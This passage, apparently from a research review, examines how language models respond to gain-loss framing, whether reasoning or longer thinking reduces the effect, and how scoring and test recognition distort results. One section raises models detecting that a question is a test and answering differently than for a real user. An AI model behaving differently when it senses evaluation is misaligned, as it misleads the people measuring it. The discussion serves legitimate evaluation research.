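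The scoring also leaves room for error. It counts answers unrelated to the question as resistance because they aren't biased. Knipper and colleagues also extracted the models' answers automatically, by searching replies for each option and for positive or negative words nearby. This method could easily extract the wrong answer from a long piece of reasoning that weighs both surgeons. Still, the pattern holds in both the Qwen and Llama families, and o4-mini, OpenAI's reasoning model, had the highest framing score of all 45 models at 0.94. GPT-4.1, a conversational model without reasoning training, also did well, scoring 0.81.

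Emotional stories are another kind of manipulation, and models resist them well when the decision follows a rule. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested eight models on decisions in healthcare, finance and education. In one, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 where the rule requires 680. Adding a vivid story of hardship, rather than a neutral passage of about the same length, barely changed the models' decisions (effect size 0.003). If the models approved half the applications, that would be a change of about 0.15 percentage points.

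Chun and Elkins also ran the test on reasoning models to see whether longer deliberation changes the influence of emotion. But the test adds a story without redescribing the credit score, and the rule gives the correct decision in both versions. A model can pass by comparing 672 with 680 and ignoring everything else, whereas the disease problem has no such threshold.

### Reasoning models when the expected values tie

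When the options have the same expected value, reasoning models can still change their choices a great deal between gain and loss scenarios. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested five models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its thinking mode. Each model answered the gain version and the loss version of each scenario 25 times. Each scenario offered a safe option, a moderately risky one and a very risky one, all with the same expected value. Payne scored these options 0, 1 and 2, and subtracted the average score in the gain version from the average in the loss version. A positive result means the model took more risk in the loss version.

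| Scenario | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.64 | +1.80 | +1.68 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.28 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Border dispute | +0.27 | +0.64 | +0.56 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.13 | +0.40 | +0.45 |
| Trade route | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Business merger | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.24 |
| Career change | −0.48 | −0.56 | −0.60 |

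The two Claude columns show the same model with and without thinking, so size and family can't explain any difference between them. Thinking made the effect slightly smaller in some scenarios and slightly larger in others. The direction of the effect also depended on the subject, and all five models took less risk in the loss version of the career scenario.

However, the two versions often describe different situations. In the gain version of the championship scenario, the score is tied with two minutes left. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind. A sensible coach would take more risks when far behind, because a safe strategy that stops the deficit from growing by half a point still loses the game. The options have equal expected values in points, but the coach cares about the chance of winning. The change of more than 1.6 on a two-point scale is therefore not evidence that o3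 violated description invariance.

Payne also tested GPT-4o and o3 on versions of the scenarios written only in mathematical symbols, and the gain-loss effect vanished. Payne takes this as evidence that the bias comes from the language of the scenarios. But removing the language also removed the tied game and the 15-point deficit, and so any good reason to choose differently. The symbolic results show that o3 doesn't automatically take more risks whenever numbers stand for losses, but not whether it would treat two verbal descriptions of the same situation alike.

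Calculating expected values did not protect the models either. How often they calculated them in their written rationales did not correlate significantly with the size of the effect. We should expect this if the options tie on expected value and the model has to use the rest of the scenario to decide. Ge and colleagues did not test reasoning models on such ties, because one option in each of their pairs always had the higher expected value.

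Zhang and colleagues' advice scenarios are the closest thing to a true redescription test of reasoning models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different recommendations under gain and loss wording in about a third of cases. A model can therefore belong to the group that Ge and colleagues call insensitive to framing and still change its advice when the wording changes.

These results suggest that a model trained to reason may reverse its choice only when the options have equal expected value. In the starting-money version of the $5,000 gamble, a model that reasons well should choose the gamble in both frames, because it has the higher expected value. If the sure amount were $4,000 instead of $3,500, the options would tie and the same model could reverse. Running both versions of both problems in separate conversations, with the order of the options balanced, would show whether training to reason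 removes the effect of wording or only helps when one option has a higher expected value.

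## Does giving a model more time to think reduce the effect?

Comparing a reasoning model with a conversational one can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually differ in other ways. Many recent models let the user switch thinking off or limit its length, so researchers can give one model the same problems with thinking on and off. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same, so differences between models can't explain a change in its answers.

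*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which studies how thinking changes the way models interpret "some" and "or", notes that the switch also changes the template, the formatting that surrounds the user's prompt. The study therefore bases its claims about the amount of thinking on comparisons between longer and shorter thinking under the same template.

Comparing a model's answers with thinking on and off also can't show how reasoning training affects the framing gap, because the model has had that training even with thinking off. If the training had already changed its direct answers, the gap could be equally small in both modes.

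### Requested and actual thinking

On the dual-process account, biases should shrink as thinking increases. Kraishan tested this on seven models from the Claude, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen families, using 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing decision), availability (judging an event likely because an example comes easily to mind) and confirmation bias. The scenarios came from a benchmark of 30,000 tests that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*.

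Each scenario has a control version and a treatment version, and the model answers by choosing a point on a scale. Kraishan collected ten answers per version at each setting, for a total of 12,350 calls. The settings were ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. The models did not treat these ceilings alike:

| Ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 (thinking) | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking) |
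|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The numbers are the average thinking tokens each model actually used. Claude stayed under every ceiling, and well under the higher ones. For GPT-5.1, the service relaying the requests converted each ceiling into an effort level, and all three positive ceilings produced about the same amount of thinking. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 ignored the limit and kept thinking even at a ceiling of zero. Kraishan excluded those zero-ceiling answers and used the related chat models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct, as the comparison without thinking.

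Raising the ceiling from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens therefore led Claude to do about 40% more thinking and the other three models less than 10% more. No model did close to eight times as much thinking, so similar results at both ceilings would not show that thinking eight times as much makes no difference. A higher limit also had little effect on token use in an unrelated search task in *TimeStampEval* (2025), where Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used 600 to 850 tokens whether its budget was 1,000 or 20,000.

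Kraishan avoided this mistake by relating bias to the number of tokens each model used. But the model largely determines that number itself, and it may use more tokens when a prompt is confusing, so a correlation between token count and bias doesn't necessarily mean that one causes the other. The count would also miss any reasoning in the models' visible replies.

### The signed score and its size

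Kraishan's score for each scenario is

s = k × (average treatment answer − average control answer) / (number of options − 1)

where k is either +1 or −1 and is meant to make s positive when the model moves in the direction that the bias predicts for people. Suppose a model's average rating is 6 out of 7 in the control version and 4 in the treatment version. It has moved by two of the six possible steps, so s is −0.33 if k is +1 and +0.33 if k is −1.

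The absolute value, |s|, ignores direction, and chance inflates it just as it inflates absolute framing gaps. If answers on a seven-point scale vary with a standard deviation of one point, ten answers per version would give an average |s| of about 0.06 even with no bias.

### Did thinking reduce the biases?

The reasoning model did not have a lower |s| than its comparator in any of the four families. On average, |s| was 0.031 higher with reasoning, indicating more bias, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .157). The increase ranged from 0.015 for Qwen to 0.056 for OpenAI, where GPT-5.1 was compared with itself with thinking off.

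The 95% interval for the average runs from −0.010 to +0.074, and typical scores are 0.24 to 0.30, so a large benefit across all six biases is unlikely. This is much weaker evidence about framing alone, because halving the average framing score would lower the six-bias average by only about 0.03, which small increases in the other biases could offset.

The five loss-aversion scenarios also make |s| hard to interpret. According to Malberg and colleagues, they offer a sure gain or a gamble that could lose money, and the two versions differ only in which option comes first. If a model firmly prefers the gamble in both versions, its answer moves from one end of the scale to the other, so its |s| is close to 1 even though its preference never changed, while a model that always picks the first option scores 0.

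Kraishan recognises that a model maximising expected value could produce the large scores on these five scenarios, yet includes the scenarios in a measure of susceptibility to irrelevant features. Thinking would produce the entire difference of +0.031 if it only made the models more decisive on these five, raising |s| by 0.19, and left the other 25 unchanged.

Within each model, |s| did not reliably fall as thinking tokens increased. For Claude, it rose by 0.003 with each doubling of tokens (p = .259 after allowing for differences between scenarios). For GPT-5.1, it rose by 0.008 (p = .018), but Kraishan treats this as a comparison of thinking on and off because GPT-5.1 used nearly the same number of tokens at every ceiling above zero.

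Much the same is true of Claude. On the analysis's logarithmic scale, going from no thinking to 437 tokens counts as almost nine doublings, while going from 437 to 620 counts as only half of one. The result is therefore better evidence for the effect of adding some thinking than for the effect of extending it.

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 always thought, so their results could in principle show what additional thinking does, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish a decline or rule one out. For Qwen3, |s| fell by 0.066 per doubling in tokens (p = .213). Over its observed range of roughly 500 to 3,400 tokens, that would add up to a drop of about 0.18, more than half of its average score. A simpler analysis of the same model found no trend (p = .805).

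### Did framing really run backwards?

Kraishan's most surprising result is that framing had a negative signed score in all seven models, averaging −0.336. This would mean the wording affected the models strongly but in the opposite direction from people. Kraishan suggests that heavy tuning on human preferences may have pushed the models past neutrality.

Malberg and colleagues say their framing scenarios test attribute framing. The control version gives a percentage in positive terms, and the treatment version gives its complement in negative terms. For instance, a manager might rate a supplier from 1 to 7 after reading that 92% of deliveries arrive on time, or that 8% arrive late. The two descriptions are equivalent, so different ratings violate description invariance. But the scenarios don't offer a sure option and a gamble, so they don't show whether the model would switch between the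 two.

People usually give the lower rating to the negative version. If the models did the opposite, a score of −0.336 would mean that they rated the supplier about two points higher when the prompt mentioned the late deliveries. That would be odd, because the models Lior and colleagues tested shifted in the same direction as people when sentences were reworded, and Zhang and colleagues' models reported more risk under loss wording.

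The scoring offers a simpler explanation. Leaving aside a version for tests that need a reference value, Malberg and colleagues' formula is

m = k × (control answer − treatment answer) / (the larger of the two answers)

Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer, and Kraishan does the reverse. A model that goes from 6 in the positive version to 4 in the negative version has followed the human pattern. With k = +1, Malberg and colleagues' formula gives this model +0.33 and Kraishan's gives it −0.33. If Kraishan used the benchmark's values of k without changing their sign, ordinary human-like framing would look like a reversal.

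Malberg and colleagues found an average framing score of +0.41 across 20 models. Kraishan suggests the disagreement may come from differences in sampling, scenarios or the age of the models, but a sign error would also explain it. A sign error could also explain why escalation of commitment, confirmation bias and loss aversion score in the opposite direction from the one expected in every model, while anchoring does not. Malberg and colleagues' full formula can measure how far each answer is from a reference value, and the anchor would be a natural choice. With the anchor as the reference value and k = +1, a shift towards it gives a positive score. Kraishan's formula would also give a positive score if the anchors were mostly high and pulled the estimates up.

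Kraishan may have corrected k, since the paper describes positive scores as always meaning the human direction. A true reversal is also possible. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B reversed the usual gain-loss pattern by about 46 points under one persona. The average ratings would show whether the reversal is real. If the negative version was rated lower, the models followed the human pattern, whatever the sign of the score.

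A sign error wouldn't affect |s|, so the comparison of reasoning models with their siblings would still hold. It would change the interpretation of the overall signed scores of Claude and GPT-5.1, which became slightly more negative with thinking. Kraishan describes this as drifting further from the human direction, but if the sign is wrong for most of the biases, thinking may have made these models slightly more like people.

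In Kraishan's study, none of the six biases showed a reliable trend with tokens after correction for multiple tests. But the study used only five framing scenarios, so a moderate benefit for framing could easily have gone unnoticed, and even a correctly signed average would be weak evidence about framing in general. The study therefore gives little reason to expect more thinking to remove attribute framing, and it doesn't test risky-choice framing at all. It can't overturn the findings that reasoning models resist framing better (Knipper and colleagues) and follow expected value more closely (Ge and colleagues).

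### Reasoning against an anchor in negotiations

Anchoring persisted in all seven of Kraishan's models, but it affected reasoning models less in some simulated price negotiations. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one model sell an item to another, using 161 products and prices from a dataset based on online classified advertisements. In some negotiations they told the seller to open above its target price, and in some of those they also told the buyer about this tactic. They ran 322 negotiations per condition.

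They scored the buyer 1 for paying its target price and 0 for paying the most it should accept. The table shows how much the buyer's score fell when the seller used an anchor:

| Buyer | Not told of the tactic | Told of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

For an apartment that the seller hoped to rent out for $2,550 and the buyer hoped to get for $1,530, a fall of 0.40 means the buyer pays about $286 more. OpenAI's o1 lost less than GPT-4o only when the researchers told it about the tactic, while QwQ lost significantly less than Qwen2.5 whether or not it was told. In one negotiation, the seller opened at $2,850. GPT-4o, which had been told about the tactic, settled at $2,400, and o1 settled at $1,950.

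These comparisons are between different models. QwQ is based on Qwen2.5, so that pair is closer than most, but QwQ also had further training. Takenami and colleagues did not run either reasoning model with its thinking off, so the improvement could come from training that made the models better at bargaining, whether or not they use a long chain of thought.

The tasks also differ in the information available for reasoning. A buyer knows its target price and can keep referring to it, however high the seller opens. In Malberg and colleagues' example of an anchoring test, a marketing manager must decide whether to allocate more than 87% of a budget to a promotion and then choose an amount. The description of the situation deliberately contains no numbers, so a model that thinks for longer still has no other figure to compare with the 87%.

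Kraishan's instruction to restate the numbers before answering didn't supply an alternative either. It lowered the anchoring score by only 0.015, compared with an average of 0.163. Even if that reduction is real, it is less than a tenth of the effect.

### Studies that switch thinking on and off

Few studies have switched thinking on and off for gain-loss choices. Payne's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4 in both modes comes closest. Thinking had little consistent effect, but the gain and loss scenarios often described different situations. Chandramouli and Gernand used matched gain and loss wordings but ran Gemini 2.5 Flash only with thinking off.

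*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models' risky choices fit expected-utility theory better when they think before answering. The models also showed only weak loss aversion and treated probabilities roughly linearly. This makes it more likely that thinking would help when one option has the higher expected value, but it doesn't show how the models would choose in the disease problem, where the options have equal expected value.

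Thinking can also strengthen a bias. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested whether models apply a practical constraint when it matters and stop applying it once it has been removed from the problem. With thinking on, all four models did about as well as without it when the constraint applied, but they were right at most 22% of the time once it had been removed. Claude Opus 4.6's bias score rose from 0.28 to 0.85, and GPT-5.4's rose from 0.03 to 0.57. Most of the change appeared with a thinking budget of 256 tokens, and increasing the budget to 16,384 moved the scores by no more than 0.05. This small difference would not show the effect of longer thinking if the models used similar amounts of thinking at the higher budgets, as Kraishan's did.

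Averages across models can hide how uneven the effect of thinking is. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) had models from seven families allocate health care between two patients, with the option of choosing at random. Thinking raised the overall share of random allocations from 81.5% to 88.0%, but two models accounted for most of the change. DeepSeek-v4-Pro's share of choices for patient A fell from 32.8% to 1.7%, whereas five families chose that patient at most 5% of the time with or without thinking. The study did not test framing, but averaging across models could hide a similar pattern in a study that did.

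### Controlling the length of thinking

Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios would make a good test of switching thinking on. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a 27-point gap with thinking off, and the researchers could rerun the prompts with thinking on and record the tokens it used. With 120 answers per frame in each mode, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be about 10 to 12 points. That is small enough to detect the gap disappearing, but barely small enough to detect it halving.

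To study the amount of thinking, researchers need to control its length directly, which is easier with models they run themselves. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) does this with DeepSeek-R1 and similar models. To skip thinking, the researchers prefill the thinking section with a sentence saying that thinking is finished. To limit it, they wait until the model reaches a set number of tokens, then insert the marker that ends the section, which forces an answer. This would enforce a limit even on a model like DeepSeek-R1, which ignored Kraishan's.

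A hard limit can cut the model off in the middle of a calculation, so a larger framing gap at 200 tokens might come from the interruption. *Entertain, then Cancel* also runs each item eight times without a limit and sorts the answers by how long the model thought. For gain-loss problems, researchers could use both methods and check whether the model had stated both the number of survivors and the number of deaths before its thinking ended. If the gap shrank only when both numbers appeared, translating between survivors and deaths would explain the reduction better than the length of thinking.

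## What else could make a model's answers match across frames?

A model that gives the same answer in both frames may have worked out that the two descriptions are equivalent. But it could also have followed a rule that doesn't require recognizing the equivalence, or remembered the answer to a famous problem. Researchers can tell many of these possibilities apart by varying the gamble's chance of success and checking where the model switches between options in each frame.

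### Ways to give the same answer twice

The simplest policy that could make a model's answers match is to always take the sure option. In the disease problem this satisfies description invariance, because the same programme is certain in both frames. It can fail on other problems, because some rewordings remove the sure option. Suppose a player has a 50% chance of reaching the second round of a game, and must choose beforehand between $40 for certain in that round and an 80% chance of $60. This can also be described as a choice between a 50% chance of $40 and a 40% chance of $60. Neither option is certain in the second description, so the policy doesn't determine a choice.

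A model could instead maximise expected value and break ties, such as the one in the disease problem, by a fixed rule. Its answers would then match across all wordings that give the outcomes and their probabilities, provided that the tie-breaking rule depends on the outcomes (such as "take the certain option") and not on the wording (such as "take the option that sounds more hopeful").

A model with a stable attitude to risk might value survivors by the square root of their number, which makes it cautious. If it converts 400 deaths into 200 survivors before applying the formula, it will choose the same way in both frames. Applying the formula to gains and losses separately, as in prospect theory, would produce the usual reversal. A stable attitude to risk therefore makes the answers match across frames only if the model applies it to the final outcomes.

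Declining to choose also avoids reversals. In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) asked six models a framing question about stocks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini and Mistral Large refused to answer. A researcher who only counted reversals would give all three a perfect score. A model that always declines is consistent across frames but not very useful. If a model declines only sometimes, it may do so more often under one wording. In Zhang and colleagues' advice scenarios, most changes of recommendation were to or from "uncertain".

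Counting invalid responses can also make the framing gap look smaller. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) compared two logically equivalent prompts, with 1,640 responses to each. The models failed to give a valid choice 98 times on the first prompt and 166 times on the second. Of all responses, 4.3% chose option B on the first prompt and 68.8% on the second, a difference of 64.5 percentage points. Among valid choices alone, the difference was 72 points.

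Finally, a model could give matching answers to a known problem by recalling the solution, without using a rule that would carry over to a new problem. Shaikh and colleagues' altered versions of the Monty Hall problem show how recall can go wrong. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching doors improves the chance of winning a car. In one altered version, two doors hide goats and the third hides a deadly snake. If the host always reveals a goat, switching now raises the chance of meeting the snake from one in three to two in three. GPT-4o still reasoned as if it were solving the original and got the answer wrong.

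### Changing the gamble's chance of success

To separate these policies, researchers can keep the sure option at 200 of 600 people saved and give the gamble a 1/4, 1/3 or 1/2 chance of saving everyone. The gamble then saves 150, 200 or 300 people on average. In the loss frame, the sure option is 400 certain deaths, and the gamble has the same three chances that nobody dies. The table shows what each policy predicts for a model that follows it without error:

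| Policy | 1/4 chance | 1/3 chance | 1/2 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure option | Sure in both frames | Sure in both | Sure in both |
| Maximise expected value, take the sure option if tied | Sure in both | Sure in both | Gamble in both |
| Maximise expected value, gamble if tied | Sure in both | Gamble in both | Gamble in both |
| Value survivors by their square root | Sure in both | Sure in both | Sure in both |
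| Always decline | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Maximise expected value, decline if tied | Sure in both | Neither | Gamble in both |
| Recall "sure" for the original numbers, otherwise follow the frame | Gain: sure; loss: gamble | Sure in both | Gain: sure; loss: gamble |
| Apply the square root to gains and losses separately | Gain: sure; loss: gamble | Gain: sure; loss: gamble | Gain: sure; loss: gamble |

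Real models sometimes vary their answers, so researchers would plot the share of answers choosing the sure option against the gamble's chance of success, with one curve for each frame. If G(p) is that share in the gain frame when the chance is p, and L(p) is the share in the loss frame, description invariance requires G(p) = L(p) at every p. The curves can fall anywhere as long as they match, so a model that starts gambling when the chance reaches 1/4 and one that never gambles can both be invariant.

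Three probabilities aren't enough to separate every policy. The model that values survivors by their square root gambles only when p × √600 is greater than √200, which means p must be above about 0.58. All three probabilities are below that, so this model looks the same as one that always takes the sure option. Adding a gamble with a 90% chance of success would separate them. That gamble saves 540 people on average, so only a very cautious chooser, or one that ignores the numbers, would still prefer to save 200.

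Mild caution can also look like maximising expected value. A model that values survivors by their number raised to the power 0.88 switches to the gamble when its chance of success is about 38%. In the table, this model's answers would match those of a model that maximises expected value and takes the sure option when tied. A gamble with a 36% chance would distinguish them. The model maximising expected value would take it because it saves 216 people on average, but the mildly cautious model would not.

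Recall is harder to identify. The table assumes that changing the numbers stops the model from recalling its answer, but GPT-4o applied the familiar reasoning to an altered Monty Hall problem. A model that did the same here might choose the sure option at all three probabilities, just as a model that always takes the sure option would.

The last row shows why matching answers at one probability can be misleading. That model takes the gamble when the probability is above about 0.58 in the gain frame and above about 0.18 in the loss frame. Its choice changes with the frame only between those two probabilities, so researchers who tested only 0.10 and 0.90 would find no framing effect.

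The distance between the switch points measures the effect. Here it is about 0.39, so in the loss frame the model accepts a gamble that saves 236 fewer people on average than it would require in the gain frame.

### Studies that varied the numbers

*Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, an early study of this kind, tested GPT-3 with populations from 60 to 6,000 people and gambles whose chance of saving everyone ranged from 1/6 to 5/6. The sure option changed to match, so the two options had the same expected value in all 704 prompts. For example, with 600 people and a 5/6 chance, the sure option saved 500.

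This design can show how a model breaks ties, but not whether it would switch to an option with a higher expected value. In the gain frame, GPT-3 mostly took the sure option when the gamble's chance of success was below one-half and mostly gambled when it was above, so it did not break ties by a fixed preference for one option. Valuing survivors by the square root of their number doesn't explain this either, since that would favor the sure option on every prompt. GPT-3's answers seem to fit a rough rule of gambling when the odds are better than even.

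The results at a probability of exactly one-half are less certain. The design had only 32 prompts per frame there, so if GPT-3 answered each prompt once, the 25-point framing gap has a margin of error of about 22 points.

Shaikh and colleagues first asked which of two stocks a model would buy if stock B made a profit 70% of the time, then repeated the question with stock B making a loss 30% of the time. GPT-4o switched from B to A. They then varied the percentage in the loss wording from 0 to 100 and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer. GPT-4o avoided the described stock whenever its chance of a loss was above zero. They report that GPT-4o-mini tolerated a chance of loss of up to 20%.

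They use the term "cognitive bias barrier" for the point at which a model treats a low chance of loss as good news. But they varied the percentage only in the loss wording, so the study doesn't show whether the gain and loss curves match. A model might avoid a stock that loses 10% of the time and also avoid one that profits 90% of the time. The question doesn't describe the other stock or give the size of the profits and losses, so a model can't use expected value to choose. The two wordings may not even be equivalent, because a stock could sometimes break even.

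The comparison between the two models is also unclear because GPT-4o-mini was asked about stock A according to the text, but about stock B according to a caption. Its preference for B at low percentages shows tolerance of small losses only if the question was about B. Its curve had peaks at multiples of ten, so a test using only round numbers could misrepresent how its preferences change.

Newer studies include other parts of the test. Zhang and colleagues varied the chance of success in both frames and deliberately avoided near-certain outcomes. Loss wording raised the models' risk scores by less as success became more likely, so the gap between the frames narrowed but didn't close. Some of the narrowing could come from the 1-to-5 scale, since a score near 1 has little room to fall. The scenarios had no sure option, so they can't show where a model would switch between a safe choice and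 a gamble.

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) separates attitude to risk from expected value more cleanly. It uses 10,000 questions in which a risky and a safer option have the same expected value, and another 10,000 in which the expected values differ. The probability of the higher payoff ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. All the payoffs are positive, so a framing test would also need versions that describe the same outcomes as losses.

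*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a model's certainty equivalents, the certain payments it treats as equal to gambles. It tests four probabilities for both gains and losses, with 100 repetitions of each choice. But the losses are the gains with their signs reversed, which makes them different gambles, so different certainty equivalents don't violate description invariance. The same method would work well on two descriptions of one gamble.

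A model can take changing odds into account and still respond in the same way. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) had GPT-4o guess which type of box held a prize and bet on the guess. The model usually chose the more common type, but its bets barely changed as the odds rose from 6:4 to 9:1. The study calls this strategy rigid, but if a correct guess wins the amount staked and a wrong guess loses it, someone maximising average winnings should bet the maximum at both odds. The survivors test avoids this ambiguity by including some gambles with a lower expected value than the sure option and some with a higher one.

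### When nearly every choice is the same

A model's sensitivity to wording can be hidden when it chooses an option close to 0% or 100% of the time. If it chooses the sure option almost every time in the gain frame, a large shift in its preferences may change only a few choices in the loss frame. This is called a ceiling effect, or a floor effect when the model almost never chooses the sure option.

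Researchers often measure such shifts in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing the sure option divided by the chance of choosing the gamble. The table shows how the same shift of −2.1 affects models with different starting points:

| Sure option in gain frame | Sure option in loss frame | Framing gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 39 |
| 90% | 52% | 38 |
| 99% | 92% | 7 |
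| 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.7 |

Chandramouli and Gernand estimated that loss wording shifted Gemini 2.5 Flash's log-odds by −2.1, both without information cards and with up to four. Yet the model's framing gap across all versions of their scenarios fell from 30 points to 8. The effect of loss wording on the log-odds was statistically significant for every model at every card limit, except for Qwen3 with two cards. Some of the small gaps therefore don't show that the models had become insensitive to wording.

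The same thing happened to some extent with GPT-3. Its framing gap was about four-fifths smaller on prompts with chances above one-half than on those with chances below it, but the effect measured in log-odds was only about three-fifths smaller.

Log-odds are hard to estimate when a model almost always chooses the same option. A model that chooses the sure option in all 120 trials could have a true rate of 97.5% or 99.9%. Those rates differ by only 2.4 points, but their log-odds are 3.7 and 6.9, so the estimated effect of wording can be very imprecise. A user who asks only this question may care more about the percentage gap. But sensitivity to wording that doesn't show up on this question could still produce reversals on another problem where the options are more evenly matched.

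A model's answer probabilities can show a shift between frames that its choices don't, even when a temperature of zero makes it give the same answer every time. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, found a model whose probabilities changed substantially with the wording while its choices hardly changed. But not every provider makes these probabilities available. Shaikh and colleagues could get them for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, but not for Claude, Gemini or Mistral Large.

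Answer probabilities are harder to use with reasoning models. Once such a model has written "so I choose the sure option", the probability of that answer will be close to 100%, even if another run would have chosen the gamble. Researchers need to sample many complete runs to find out how often the model chooses each option.

Ceiling effects may be especially common in reasoning models because their choices are more decisive. Ge and colleagues measured decisiveness as the larger of p and 1 − p, averaged across questions, where p is the share of answers choosing one of the options. Reasoning models generally scored higher than conversational ones. To find a small effect of wording in such a model, researchers should test closely spaced probabilities around the point where it switches to the gamble, because a slight shift in preference can change its choice there.

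## Is the model recognising a famous test?

Textbooks, articles and websites have reprinted the disease problem for more than forty years, usually with an explanation of what it shows about people. A language model's training data probably includes many of these accounts. If the model gives matching answers because it recognises the problem, it may not be as consistent when a user brings it a new decision.

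*Machine Psychology* (2023) criticises the common practice of giving models the original wording of psychology experiments, and recommends new wordings, characters and task orders. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) lists problems in the style of Kahneman and Tversky among those a model might get right from memory. The usual worry is that memory makes a model look better than it is, but in framing tests it could also make the model look worse.

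### Recalling the text, recalling the concept and sensing a test

A model may have memorised details of the disease problem, such as the 600 people, the 200 saved and perhaps the published percentages, but these help only with the original and close copies. A model that has learned that such questions test framing, and that the wording shouldn't change the choice, could also apply this to a new problem about a flood or a pension fund, provided it recognises the similarity.

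A model can also detect that a question is a test without identifying the specific test. Round numbers, a missing backstory and a demand for the letter A or B are rare in real requests for advice, and a model might answer such questions more cautiously than it answers a real user.

Models can often identify what a test measures without being able to reproduce its text. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, which tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality and values. With the most informative word in a questionnaire item hidden, the models filled it in correctly 39% of the time on average. They scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 when shown the whole item and asked which trait or value it measures. These questionnaires are only an analogy for gain-loss problems.

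The second task is easier than it looks, though. Anyone can guess that an item about being "reserved" measures extraversion without having seen the questionnaire. Similarly, a model with general knowledge of psychology could identify a new problem with a sure option and a gamble as a framing test. Keeping a problem out of the training data therefore stops a model from recalling its text, but the model could still recall what a framing test is.

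Models also differ in how much they have memorised, which complicates comparisons of reasoning models with conversational ones. GPT-5 supplied the hidden word 79% of the time, GPT-4.1 46% and GPT-4o 40%. If newer reasoning models have also memorised more of the framing literature, their smaller framing gaps could come partly from that.

Asking a model directly whether it knows a test has a different limitation, since a model that can identify the test when asked may not identify it unprompted while choosing an answer. *GenPT* (2026) asked such questions of models that can read images, using pictures from the Thematic Apperception Test, in which people make up stories about ambiguous scenes. One question was whether the picture came from a famous psychology test. The study found strong evidence that the models had trained on these materials.

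### Why recognition doesn't settle the answer

A model that remembers a puzzle with a correct answer can repeat the answer. If it remembers the puzzle about bats that fill a cave on day 60, it can say that the cave was half full on day 59. For the disease problem, it can remember only that the answers to the two versions should match. But it usually sees only one version in a conversation, so it has to pick an option it would also choose in the other version, and knowing that the answers should match doesn't tell it which option that is.

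A model that recognises the problem could respond in several ways:

| Response to recognising the problem | Sure option, gain frame | Sure option, loss frame | Framing gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure option | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Pick at random each time | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Give the usual human answer to that version | 100% | 0% | +100 |
| Avoid the usual human answer to that version | 0% | 100% | −100 |

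The model in the last row has learned that the wording biases people, and it corrects for that bias. Because it corrects each version separately, its answers fully reverse in the opposite direction from people's.

The third row is plausible because developers first train language models to predict text, and published accounts of the disease problem report different choices for its two versions. For example, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which describes a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, prints both wordings and then reports the results. On a scale from 1 (strongly favouring the sure programme) to 6 (strongly favouring the gamble), the average answer was 2.85 under the gain frame and 3.84 under the loss frame. A model trained on many such accounts could learn to reverse its choice too, though many of them also explain why people shouldn't.

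### Telling a model which experiment it is in

The most direct evidence comes from a gain-loss experiment in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. It used gpt-oss-120B, a reasoning model that OpenAI released with open weights. The prompt either named the study or presented the problem as a routine task. The problem itself was either the textbook disease problem or an invented one without a medical theme. The model also answered with no persona, with an agreeable one, or with one described as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others". These are the framing gaps in percentage points, with about 160 answers per frame:

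| Problem | Study named? | No persona | Agreeable persona | Sceptical persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | No | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Textbook | Yes | 62 | 56 | −32 |
| Invented | No | 2 | 4 | −14 |
| Invented | Yes | 79 | 54 | −46 |

With no persona and no mention of the study, the model chose the sure option nearly every time in both frames. When the prompt named the study, the model chose the sure option in 99% of answers to the gain version of the textbook problem but only 38% of answers to the loss version. This gap is slightly larger than the human one, and it should have stayed small if knowledge of framing experiments made this model consistent.

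The model can't have been repeating remembered percentages for the invented problem, because none existed. The study suggests that it may have learned and followed a general script in which people reverse their choices. But the study used only one textbook scenario and one invented one, so the difference between gaps of 62 and 79 points could come from the particular scenarios.

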